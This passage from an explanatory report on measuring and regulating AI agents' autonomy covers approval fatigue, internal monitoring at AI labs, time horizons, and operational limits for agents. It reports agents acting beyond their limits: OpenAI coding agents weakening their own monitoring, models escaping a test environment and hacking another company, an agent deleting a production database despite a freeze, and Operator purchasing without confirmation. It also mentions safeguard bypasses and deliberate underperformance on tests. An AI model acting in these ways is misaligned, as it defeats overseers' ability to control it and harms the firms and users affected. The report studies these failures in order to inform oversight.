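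The estimates of human involvement could be too high or too low. When researchers checked Claude's classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it said nobody was involved, but it sometimes labelled calls as involving a person when none was involved. One cause was text that a human had written but the agent was only processing, such as a customer's message. If a tenth of the calls labelled as involving a person did not, the true share of calls with human involvement would be about 66%, not 73%. Anthropic therefore calls its estimates an upper bound. But it also says that customers may review an agent's work later, in systems it cannot see, which would raise the true figure.

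Counting tool calls also gives more weight to long jobs. Suppose one coding agent edits files 200 times, while 100 customer service agents each look up an order and send a reply. Coding then accounts for half of the 400 calls but only one of the 101 agents. Software engineering made up nearly half of all calls in the study, but its share of deployments could be much smaller.

All the data come from Anthropic, whose customers may differ from OpenAI's or Google's, and cover only a few months ending in early 2026. Anthropic's model also graded its own behaviour. The grades may still be accurate, and Anthropic checked some of them against internal data, but outsiders cannot repeat the grading without the logs.

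A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), came closer to measuring autonomy itself by examining who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This split is close to the distinction Reed and colleagues draw between goal autonomy and solution autonomy. The model's speed does not affect this measure, but what the classifier counts as a meaningful decision does.

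The same study found that each prompt set off around ten actions on average. The average was about five when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about twelve when the user seemed to be an expert. Expert sessions also succeeded more often, so a long chain of unsupervised actions is not necessarily a sign of neglect.

All these Claude Code figures describe interactive sessions, in which a person is present and typing. The June study excluded non-interactive use, in which other software starts the agent, and Anthropic acknowledges that this is a substantial share of activity. Coding agents presumably have the most autonomy in non-interactive use, so the published averages probably understate how much they have overall.

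### Approval as evidence of oversight

Anthropic's February study advises governments not to require a person to approve every action an agent takes. It argues that such rules would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that governments should focus instead on whether people can monitor agents and intervene.

The company has a commercial interest in this advice. A typical session in the June study has about four prompts, each leading to ten actions, so requiring approval for every action would mean about 40 approvals per session. At ten seconds each, they would take almost seven minutes, and a product that requires this is harder to sell. The evidence for the advice is also incomplete. The study shows that experienced users move away from approvals, but it did not compare how many harmful actions get through under each kind of supervision.

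A user's approval of a coding agent's action can mean little. Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic figures cited in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. Anthropic says this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Supervisors of automated cars lose concentration in much the same way.

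A high approval rate does not prove fatigue, since most requests may deserve approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. A careful user rejects those 20 and another 50 that are unhelpful. A careless user rejects 70 at random and approves about 19 of the harmful ones. Both have an approval rate of 93%. An auditor who sees only that rate, or a log showing that a person clicked "yes" each time, cannot tell whether the user was careful. IMDA's suggestion to track how often reviewers overrule an agent has the same problem. A better test would be to insert requests that a careful reviewer should refuse and count how many are approved.

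Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that from 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would default to auto mode, which lets the agent work for longer without asking for approval. Users who had set a different default kept it. Anthropic says that auto mode caught more dangerous commands in its tests than manual review did, though this result is less impressive if the reviewers had stopped reading the commands.

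The change makes the February figures hard to compare with later ones. Before it, users had to turn on automatic approval themselves, so the share who did was some evidence of how much they trusted the agent. Now a beginner who has never opened the settings gets more autonomy than most experienced users had chosen about six months earlier. A chart of autonomy in use would probably show a jump in August, even though neither the model nor users' opinions of it had changed.

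### Agents inside Anthropic

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of the company's research and development AI does. Days earlier, its chief executive had called for AI companies to coordinate a slowdown, as Wheatley reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures, the first two of which concern autonomy: how much of the research AI performs, how well people and systems oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

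The research measure sorts work by level of automation. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. According to Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary, more than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none was fully autonomous. Claude therefore collaborated without leading in roughly two thirds or more of the work.

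The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that an agent "leading" a task completes most of it from a broad prompt but still works under human supervision. In one example, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer is an approver on the scale by Feng and colleagues.

The index weights each task by how long it would take a person. If Claude led one 30-hour task and collaborated on 70 one-hour tasks, it would have led 30% of the work by human time but only 1 of the 71 tasks. Both measures are valid, but a rule would have to specify which one to use. Claude also supplies some of the ratings, and Park notes that outside verification would require a shared method and a third party or another company's model to check the judging model.

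On Anthropic's most heavily used internal platform, about 30,000 agents were active at once. Automated monitors checked all of their actions and blocked 0.002%, or one in 50,000. People reviewed about 50 cases a week. If each agent took 1,000 actions in a week, the monitors would check 30 million actions and block 600, while people would still review only about 50 cases. Human approval of individual actions plays almost no part in a system of that size, so its safety depends on how well the monitors work.

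Coverage does not measure how well monitors catch dangerous actions. A monitor that inspected every action and missed every dangerous one would still have 100% coverage. Park writes that outsiders would also need the share of known misbehaviour that the monitors catch, and independent attempts to get past them. The monitors may also need protecting. OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, which would let them check these numbers.

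### Delegated work at OpenAI

OpenAI measures how often its agents complete the tasks researchers give them. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that success rates had generally risen since January, but that over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from 18 November, used an updated method. EconoTimes gives the report's estimates for tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

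| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures measure autonomy in use, so they partly reflect how researchers behave. If a researcher steps in out of impatience, the task no longer counts as unassisted, even if the agent would have finished it. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI cautions that these choices may have changed. If so, the figures do not isolate improvements in the agents.

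The effect could be large, because success depends heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Suppose researchers had delegated 30 tasks of the first kind and 70 of the second in March, then 70 of the first and 30 of the second in October. The overall success rate would have risen from 41% to 63% even if the agents had not improved. OpenAI's real mix surely changed less than this, but the published averages do not show how much it changed.

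The company's data suggest that the agents' running time also limits supervision. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, The Rundown AI reports. A researcher who spent an eight-hour day only watching agents could give about ten and a half minutes to each hour of the agents' work. The agents still depend on people for direction. Researchers criticised the agents' research judgment, and OpenAI's September report found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents produced.

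### Why tests and workplaces disagree

Test results look far stronger than these figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks that would take a person "at least" 16 hours, and later models reached tasks of about a working week. But at OpenAI in October, agents working alone failed more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

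Ramez Naam argues that the workplace figures are more believable than the benchmarks. He says benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier, so forecasters who extend METR's trend greatly overestimate what AI can do alone. He finds that benchmark-based estimates of the time horizon at 80% success are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. For the best models on 1 September, the benchmark estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central figure of 12 minutes for OpenAI.

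An 80% horizon of twelve minutes is roughly consistent with OpenAI's numbers, even though agents complete nearly half of tasks lasting two to four hours. If the two bands are treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, fitting the kind of curve that METR uses to the October success rates of 46% and 35% gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Success falls so slowly as tasks get longer that agents are reliable only on very short tasks. The 80% horizon therefore lies far outside the range of the two data points, and a small change in either would move it a lot.

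One reply to Naam is that the size of the gap depends on how he converts between indices. He estimates benchmark performance by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR's time horizons. The gap also depends heavily on the choice of models. For OpenAI, the ratio is 33 when he matches models and 133 when he takes the frontier on 1 September. The figure of 26.7 hours at 80% success is an extrapolation, because METR's tasks could reliably measure only up to 16 hours at the time. Naam acknowledges the objection that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure.

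Task selection could also explain part of the gap. METR chooses tasks that it knows a person can complete, whereas a researcher may give an agent a task that nobody could do, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea is wrong. Suppose 15% of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible. Agents would then have completed 54% and 41% of the possible tasks in the two bands, and the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of about 33 minutes instead of 16. That would roughly halve the ratio between METR's estimate and this one, but a large gap would remain. Selection can also have the opposite effect, because researchers who know their agents' weaknesses will keep the hardest work for themselves, which makes the workplace figures look better than they would if people delegated at random.

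Some of the gap between the two kinds of data also reflects how readily people step in, rather than a lack of ability in the agents. In a test nobody may intervene, so an agent that gets stuck has time to recover. At work, a researcher who sees an agent struggling will often help, out of impatience or because it is good management, and a task the agent might have finished alone then counts as an assisted success.

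Testing models on real work avoids part of this problem, because testers can give every model the same tasks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) describes a November test in which the institute gave six models tasks from its own work. None of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee. This supports Naam's view that ordinary work is harder for AI than benchmark scores suggest, though the evidence comes from one organisation and does not quantify the difference.

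The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. METR's assessment of the company offers limited support for this, since it found that AI was speeding up research there. But according to a summary by Globaia, the speedup came mainly from AI assisting researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing success rates by task length, as OpenAI has, but Naam complains that it has released nothing as detailed.

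## What bounded machines teach about regulating AI agents

Tests and usage logs give such uncertain figures for an agent's autonomy that a regulator may prefer to limit what the agent can do. The rules for robots, cars and weapons already set such limits.

### Three sets of limits

| | Industrial robots | Automated cars | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on | Space, speed, force and pressure | Roads, places, weather and speed | Types of target, area and duration |
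| Who sets them | Integrator, following a standard | Manufacturer; in Britain, ministers authorise the conditions | Commander and operator, within what officials have approved |
| How others check them | Measure distances, stopping times and contact forces | Review the safety case, run tests, collect crash reports | Legal review and tests before fielding |
| What happens at the limit | Protective stop | Car stops safely or a person takes over | Under the US Directive, the weapon ends the attack or asks its operator |
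| Who answers for failure | Integrator for the installation, manufacturer for the robot | Driver up to level 2; in Britain, a named company once the car drives itself | Commander, operator and state, though lawyers dispute the shares |

All three sets of rules assess the machine in the setting where it is used. An integrator has to consider the blade in the robot's gripper, a self-driving car can pass under British rules on motorways and fail in town, and whether an army may launch a munition depends on who is in the area it will search.

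The machine or its surroundings also enforce most of the limits. A fence works whatever the robot's software does, and a level 4 car has to stop by itself at the limit of its operational design domain. Level 2 cars are the main exception, because the driver has to notice that the road has become unsuitable.

Finally, a change of task or setting requires a new assessment. Under the EU's new machinery rules, anyone who substantially modifies a machine, for example by replacing its control system, becomes its "manufacturer", according to the testing company Intertek (2025). The US Directive requires new tests when a weapon's behaviour changes, including through machine learning.

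### What carries over to software agents

Of the practices used to regulate bounded machines, assessing the whole installation carries over best to AI agents. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) distinguishes the model, the agent built around it, and the deployed system, which includes the operators and their organisation. Some failures appear only in the deployed system. In one of the paper's scenarios, three subagents separately plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan is sound on its own, but the plans assume different troop positions, so testing the subagents one by one would miss the fault.

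An agent's environment is harder to describe in advance than a car's. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, but a few variables describe a car's operational design domain well enough for carmakers to test a sample of it. No such short list of variables describes an office agent's environment. The agent also chooses what to read, and may mistake text on a web page for an instruction. Unlike the bad weather that makes a car more likely to crash, a fraudster can adapt to an agent's defences.

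An agent's tools also change much faster than a robot's. Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute counted 177,436 public tools created for agents between November 2024 and February 2026, or roughly 2,500 a week (*How are AI agents used?*, 2026). This count does not measure how often any one agent gains a tool. But tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending money, rose from 27% to 65% of use, as estimated from downloads. Much of the growth came from general tools such as browser control, which let an agent reach almost anything its user can log in to.

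If every new tool required a reassessment, a firm might have to reassess its agent every week, and would soon be tempted to stop reporting changes. A rule could instead require reassessment when an agent gains a new kind of power, such as the ability to make payments as well as read data. This rule would still miss changes in the agent's memory, which Richard and colleagues warn can alter its behaviour without anyone declaring a change.

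A second factory robot needs its own arm, fence and floor space, but a firm can start fifty copies of an AI agent in a minute, all with the same faults. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) argues that a ceiling on each action is therefore not enough. Firms also need a combined ceiling across agents that share a model, because one update can change them all at once.

The hardest thing to replace is the physical measurement. An integrator can measure the force of a robot's push in newtons, but leaked medical information has no such unit. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, adapt methods from aviation and nuclear power. A language model checks whether an agent broke a rule and grades the harm as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). The score is then

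safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Suppose one agent commits seven low-severity violations in 100 tasks, and another commits three low-severity ones and deletes a database. Both get a safety score of 1 − 0.0175 = 0.9825. Rabanser and colleagues recognise that averages hide rare disasters, so they leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate constraint. Their grades are useful for comparing agents, but an inspector can't use them to judge how much harm is acceptable, the way they could use a pain threshold.

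### Limits that software can enforce

Several limits on software resemble those on machines, though each leaves a gap.

| Limit | Nearest machine equivalent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Cap on force | Many small payments; harm that costs no money |
| Access rights | Fence | Misuse of access that the agent needs |
| Reversible actions only | Speed low enough to stop in time | Other people act on a mistake before anyone reverses it |
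| Closed environment | Fenced cell | Faults in the finished work; tasks that need the outside world |
| Time limit | Short flight time for a munition | Damage in the first few seconds |

None of these works if it exists only as an instruction to the model. In July 2025 an agent deleted a company's production database during a code freeze, although it had acknowledged the order not to touch the database. *Bounded Loops* (2026) observes that nothing in the software enforced the freeze. Rabanser and colleagues recount that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, made a purchase without the user confirmation it was supposed to get.

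Even a limit written into the software may not be enforced. *Bounded Loops* reports that its own system failed to enforce one limit, although everything an operator could inspect looked correct. The developers would have found the fault earlier by asking which test would fail if the enforcement code were deleted. Factory inspectors run a similar check when they open the gate to see whether the robot stops.

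Limits also have to apply to work an agent delegates. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes six limits for each session, including limits on computing cost, irreversible effects and the total damage an agent could do. The agent can't change them, and they can only get lower as it passes work to other agents. But a user who opens ten sessions gets ten separate allowances unless the firm also caps the total. An agent's authority can also change during a task. If a firm halves an agent's spending limit in the middle of a deal, an agent that checked its authority only at the start will continue under the old limit.

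A closed environment avoids many of these problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that agents are much easier to oversee if they can't post to the internet or edit a computer's files. These restrictions suit an agent that analyses data, but not one that has to buy something.

### Operational domains for agents

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), from the security firm Trail of Bits, was an early proposal to give general AI systems an operational design domain. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general model's risks across every possible use. Aviation authorities don't attempt this for aircraft either, and certify particular designs. The proposed domain would describe the application, the people involved, the system's interfaces, the groups it might harm and the assets at stake.

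A 2025 German specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, sets out how to define and maintain a domain for an AI system. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends it for railways and gives the example of a model that looks for defects in photographs of welds. Defining a domain for that model is much easier than for an agent, because the model receives only one kind of input.

Newer proposals adapt the domain to agents by listing permissions instead of roads and weather. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* defines an "operational envelope" with five parts: permitted actions, subject area, safety rules, regulations and level of autonomy. An agent that checks for money laundering, for instance, may report suspicious payments but may not approve loans or tell customers that it has reported them. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) has the agent act freely inside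 its envelope, ask a person at the boundary, and refuse or escalate anything outside it. Riskier actions require greater certainty that they fall inside the envelope.

The envelope's pilot generated 1,800 test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare. Scenarios based on a structured description of the industry covered 48.3% of the relevant regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for a common method that invents customer personas. But their advantage over simply asking a model to write scenarios was not statistically reliable. Because the pilot measured the quality of the tests, it provides no evidence that an agent with an envelope causes less harm.

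Another incident in the same paper shows how an envelope can omit something important. An agent being tested at a Vietnamese bank was doing a permitted task in its permitted field when it missed two matches with a sanctions list, because a faulty rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) borrows System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis used in aviation. The method starts from the losses people want to avoid and works back to the combinations of actions that could cause them. In the paper's example, an agent moves a meeting because the user has an appointment at a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases, then tells the user's colleagues why. Reading the calendar and sending email are each harmless, so the analysis has to consider them together. The resulting rules block some sequences of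 actions, require others, allow safe ones automatically and send doubtful ones to the user.

Doshi and colleagues tested the rules in a formal model, a mathematical description that a program can search for violations. The program quickly found leaks of private information without the rules and none with them, and the agent could still move meetings and notify people under the rules. The team has not yet tried the rules on a working agent, and the guarantee depends on someone having correctly labelled the appointment as private.

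Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices and concluded that existing methods can't support a broad claim that an agent is safe. They think the methods could support narrower claims about a defined mission if they mature, but they would set an expiry date on the evidence. They reached these conclusions by argument, not through trials.

### The objection that limits make agents useless

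People buy a general agent largely because they can't list every task they will want it to do. If someone must list its permitted actions in advance, it may offer little more than ordinary software. Some proposals openly give up part of this flexibility. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes preventing untrusted text from triggering any consequential action. Applied strictly, that could stop an agent from booking a hotel based on a web page it had just read.

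A robot arm, like an AI model, is a general-purpose machine, but its limits apply only to the installation it works in. A firm could similarly use one model for purchasing and for calendars, with separate limits for each. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* adds that a system with less autonomy can be given more agency. For example, an agent can have wide access if it asks before it acts, and narrower access if it works alone.

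A little evidence also suggests that limits can help an agent finish its work. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) tested an agent in a business application with and without a system of limits. With the limits, the agent completed 23 of 25 tasks and did nothing unsafe. Without them, it completed 17 and twice altered the wrong record. Access rights could not prevent these errors because the user was allowed to change both the intended record and the wrong one. Either way, the agent was at least 13 times as fast as a person working by hand.

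The trial was small, and Sohail and Haider built the system they tested. If the limits made no difference, a gap that large would still arise by chance about 7% of the time. Part of the improvement came from better error messages, which gave the model instructions for correcting a rejected request. An agent could have those messages without the limits. Still, the result suggests that limits need not make an agent useless when its tasks are known in advance.

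The objection is stronger for a personal assistant, whose owner may ask it to book a flight one day and find a plumber the next. Few owners will write a good specification. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that tried to do seven things its user had not requested. The share of these actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower among people who set rules in advance than among people who approved each action. The rule-setters had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions case by case. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through.

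Firms can at least assign the job to someone qualified. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) recommends a written authorisation profile for each deployment. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) would first require the team to justify using an agent at all, and to choose simpler software if that is enough.

### A specification for a purchasing agent

Suppose a furniture workshop wants an agent to reorder screws, sandpaper and packaging. The purchasing manager could write the agent's limits in the form an integrator might use for a robot.

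| Entry | Robot that fits car doors | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Fit one model of door | Reorder 200 listed supplies from 30 approved suppliers |
| Maximum reach | 2.5 metres | €50,000 in the company account |
| Enforced limit | 2 metres | €500 per order and €2,000 per day, for all copies together |
| Normal use | 1.6 metres | About €800 per day |
| Speed | 250 mm per second when people are near | Four orders per hour |
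| Automatic stop | Someone opens the gate | Second charge for one order, price above the agreed list, or new bank details |
| Restart | Person resets it from outside the cell | Manager reviews the order and resets it |
| New assessment | New tool, workpiece or layout | New model, kind of tool or category of goods |
| Who answers | Integrator | The firm, through the purchasing manager |

The payment service has to enforce the limits, because the model might not follow them. The nearest equivalent of braking distance is the amount the agent can spend before someone notices a mistake. If the agent misreads the stock list and the manager finds out after three hours, it could have placed 12 orders worth €6,000. The daily limit reduces that to €2,000. Three copies of the agent with separate daily limits could still spend €6,000, so the copies must share one limit.

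Spending limits do little against small frauds. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. When a seller demanded a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. They also accepted 60 of 343 quotes above the list price. These two kinds of fraud accounted for 112 of the 141 successful scams. The specification's automatic stops would catch both by comparing each charge with the order and the price list.

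The results also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine demands for a second payment, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. If the payment service blocks repeat charges, the workshop depends less on which model it picked. Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway they used to test the models. They used small budgets and scored one attempt per model at each task, so the exact rates may not apply to a workshop.

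Other frauds would get past every payment check. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulation of running an online business, every model lost some of its purchasing budget to fraudulent suppliers. Defective goods accounted for 53.4% of the money those suppliers received. To catch defective goods, the workshop needs someone to inspect deliveries, and it should pay only after that person has accepted them. The specification also wouldn't stop the agent from ordering the wrong grade of sandpaper at the right price, just as a fence doesn't stop a robot from scratching a door.

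An inspector can test much of this in an afternoon by trying to place an order for €501, submitting a charge twice, and starting a second copy of the agent to see whether the daily limit still holds. It would take longer to find out whether the manager reads a stopped order before resetting the agent.

If the workshop later wants the agent to book flights for its sales staff, the manager has to start again, even though the model and the payment service are the same. Many tickets cost more than €500 and are not refundable, prices change too often for an agreed list, and the agent would need employees' passport details.

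## Whether autonomy in use or in capability is easier to govern

The furniture workshop's specification limits one agent in one firm. A government that wanted to keep such agents safe everywhere could examine the model before release and base duties on its autonomy in capability, meaning what it can complete without help. Or it could regulate the workshop according to the agent's autonomy in use and the powers that go with it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, call a similar choice, between rules for models and rules for their uses, the "key debate" in policy on the most advanced AI.

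### The case for governing capability

Testers can measure a model's capability while its developer still holds the only copy, so a government can act before anyone is hurt. A rule on use usually takes effect only once firms have deployed an agent.

A regulator would also have far fewer parties to supervise if it examined developers rather than the firms that use their models. Suppose five developers supply the models behind agents in 200,000 firms, and a regulator has 100 inspectors who can each check 50 firms a year. They would reach each firm once every 40 years. If they examined the developers instead, 20 inspectors could work on each developer all year.

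Firms can also raise an agent's permitted autonomy by changing a setting. An inspector who finds the invoice agent drafting payments for a clerk cannot be sure that it will still do so the next day. A provider can make such a change for thousands of customers at once, as Anthropic did when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. These changes don't alter what the model can do, so an earlier capability test still applies.

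Ritchie compares AI with aircraft in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. If engineers wanted to sell a plane they thought had a one-in-five chance of crashing, governments would regulate how planes are designed, not only how airlines fly them.

### The case for governing use

A model's capability is a poor guide to the damage it will do in a particular job. A model that can complete a week-long programming task can do little harm if it only suggests newsletter titles, while a much weaker one can empty a bank account if someone gives it the password. The same model can run at almost any level of independence, as Claude Code does depending on its mode, so its capability score is the same whether a firm reads every line the agent writes or none.

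The score depends on the tools and effort that testers apply. Suppose a model finds a certain kind of software flaw in 20% of attempts. If it can make ten independent attempts and check which one worked, its chance of finding the flaw at least once is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%. The real gain is usually smaller, because models tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks. Even so, a regulator who allowed only one attempt would underestimate what the model can do for a customer with the budget for more.

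An article in Fortune (2026) argues that this problem cannot be solved before release, because a regulator would have to anticipate every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools invented after it certified the model. The article proposes a safety management system in which developers and regulators keep evaluating AI in use rather than relying on a one-time certificate.

Much of the law already concerns use. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, observes that no single law governs how companies build computers, but anyone who uses a computer to commit a crime is liable. Perault wrote the piece for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and would benefit from lighter rules on developers.

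The computer and aircraft analogies lead to opposite conclusions because the harm usually has a different source. A computer seldom does damage that its user did not intend, whereas a badly designed plane can crash even with a careful pilot. An agent that reliably follows its instructions is more like the computer, and one that may do something its user never asked for is more like the plane. Product law can cover both capability and use. For industrial robots, the manufacturer is responsible for the arm and the integrator for the installation.

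### How each does on the five tests

A usable measure of autonomy must be observable, produce the same result for different assessors, be hard to game, correlate with harm and have someone accountable for it. Neither autonomy in use nor autonomy in capability meets all five criteria.

| Test | Autonomy in capability | Autonomy in use |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | Yes, if the developer cooperates | Partly: logs show actions, but not a reviewer's attention |
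| Same answer from different assessors | Good for ranking models, poor for exact values | Depends on the unit, the scale and the evidence |
| Hard to game | A developer can supply a weak harness or train the model to do worse in tests | A firm can add an approver who reads nothing |
| Tracks harm | Ignores setting and powers | Ignores what is at stake |
| Someone answers for it | Developer | Deployer, who may know little about the model |

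Autonomy in capability is the worst guide to harm, because a regulator can't learn from a model's reported time horizon whether anyone will connect the model to a bank. Autonomy in use is a little better, since an agent that acts alone has fewer people to catch its mistakes.

Autonomy in use is probably easier to game than autonomy in capability. A firm can make its agent look supervised just by telling an employee to click "approve", whereas an examiner with better tools has some chance of discovering that a developer made a model underperform on tests.

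Both measures work poorly for rules with a sharp threshold, because METR's estimates for the strongest models have wide margins of error and inspectors may disagree about an agent's level.

Permitted autonomy, the part of autonomy in use that people fix in advance, does much better on several of these tests. An inspector can check a spending limit by trying to exceed it, a second inspector would get the same result, and the firm that chose the limit can answer for it. These advantages are a reason to regulate only what agents are permitted to do, though perhaps not a sufficient one.

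### Open-weight models and closed tasks

Open-weight models are the hardest case for a rule based on use, because anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own machines. The developer can't monitor or limit what these users do, or withdraw the model, and a user can delete the approval step and switch off the logs. A hospital or a bank that runs the model is still easy to find and has to obey the rules. But if 10,000 people download it and one in 1,000 intends harm, there are ten such people and the regulator doesn't know who they are. They can be held liable only after they do damage, and only if someone identifies them.

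A capability-based rule can at least apply before an open model is released, while the developer still controls every copy. After release, nobody can recall the model if the tests missed a dangerous ability or if someone adds one through further training or a better harness. The rule also doesn't bind developers in countries that haven't adopted it. Testing closed models would still be useful. If open models reached each level of ability a year after closed ones, the tests would give a year's warning of what people will be able to run unsupervised.

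A capability-based rule is a poor fit for a very capable model confined to a closed task. Suppose a hospital runs one of the strongest models on a computer with no network connection, solely to convert a million old records into a new format. A rule based on capability alone would impose the same duties on the hospital as on a firm whose agent operates freely on the internet. To avoid those duties, the hospital might choose a weaker model. If that raised the error rate from 0.1% to 1%, the rule would have made patients less safe by increasing the number of errors in the records from 1,000 to 10,000.

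Lawmakers could avoid this by placing the capability-based duties on the developer and none on the hospital. That would be mostly right, but the model's strength still matters to the hospital because it affects whether the task is really closed. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that earlier that year, OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, on their own initiative. A stronger model is more likely to find a way out that the technicians overlooked, so an inspector should check the hospital's isolation more thoroughly if it uses the strong model.

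### What the US government acted on in June 2026

The US government took two steps in June 2026 that depended on what models can do. In both cases officials were worried about the models' ability to hack, and autonomy was at most part of that ability.

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, was the first step. It requires security agencies to build a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then determines which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

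The order does not contain the word "autonomy". It mentions AI agents once, in a section that directs prosecutors to pursue people who use them to access data unlawfully, which is a rule about use.

Because the benchmark is secret, developers can't train their models to look harmless on it, but they also can't predict the result, and outsiders can't dispute it. The benchmark may well give higher scores to models that can hack without human help, in which case autonomy would affect the result, but outsiders can't check this. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the scheme may leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria are too narrow.

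Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known software flaws, and said other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass.

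The government gave a similar account of the cause but blamed the company. Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). A senior official attributed the export controls to the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

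The dispute was about how well the models could hack and how easily people could get past the safeguards. Nobody seems to have argued over how long the models could work alone. Safeguards limit what users may do with a model, so even this action against a model depended on whether limits on its use would hold.

The government's actions also show a drawback of capability-based rules when the threshold is not public. Later in June the administration pressed OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners, PYMNTS reports. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes it as, in practice, involuntary preapproval. According to Just Security, making preapproval compulsory would require statutory authority, which the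 order does not invoke.

The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

### Agents that exceeded their permissions

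Rules on permitted autonomy assume that an agent will stay within what people allow. Several agents did not in 2026.

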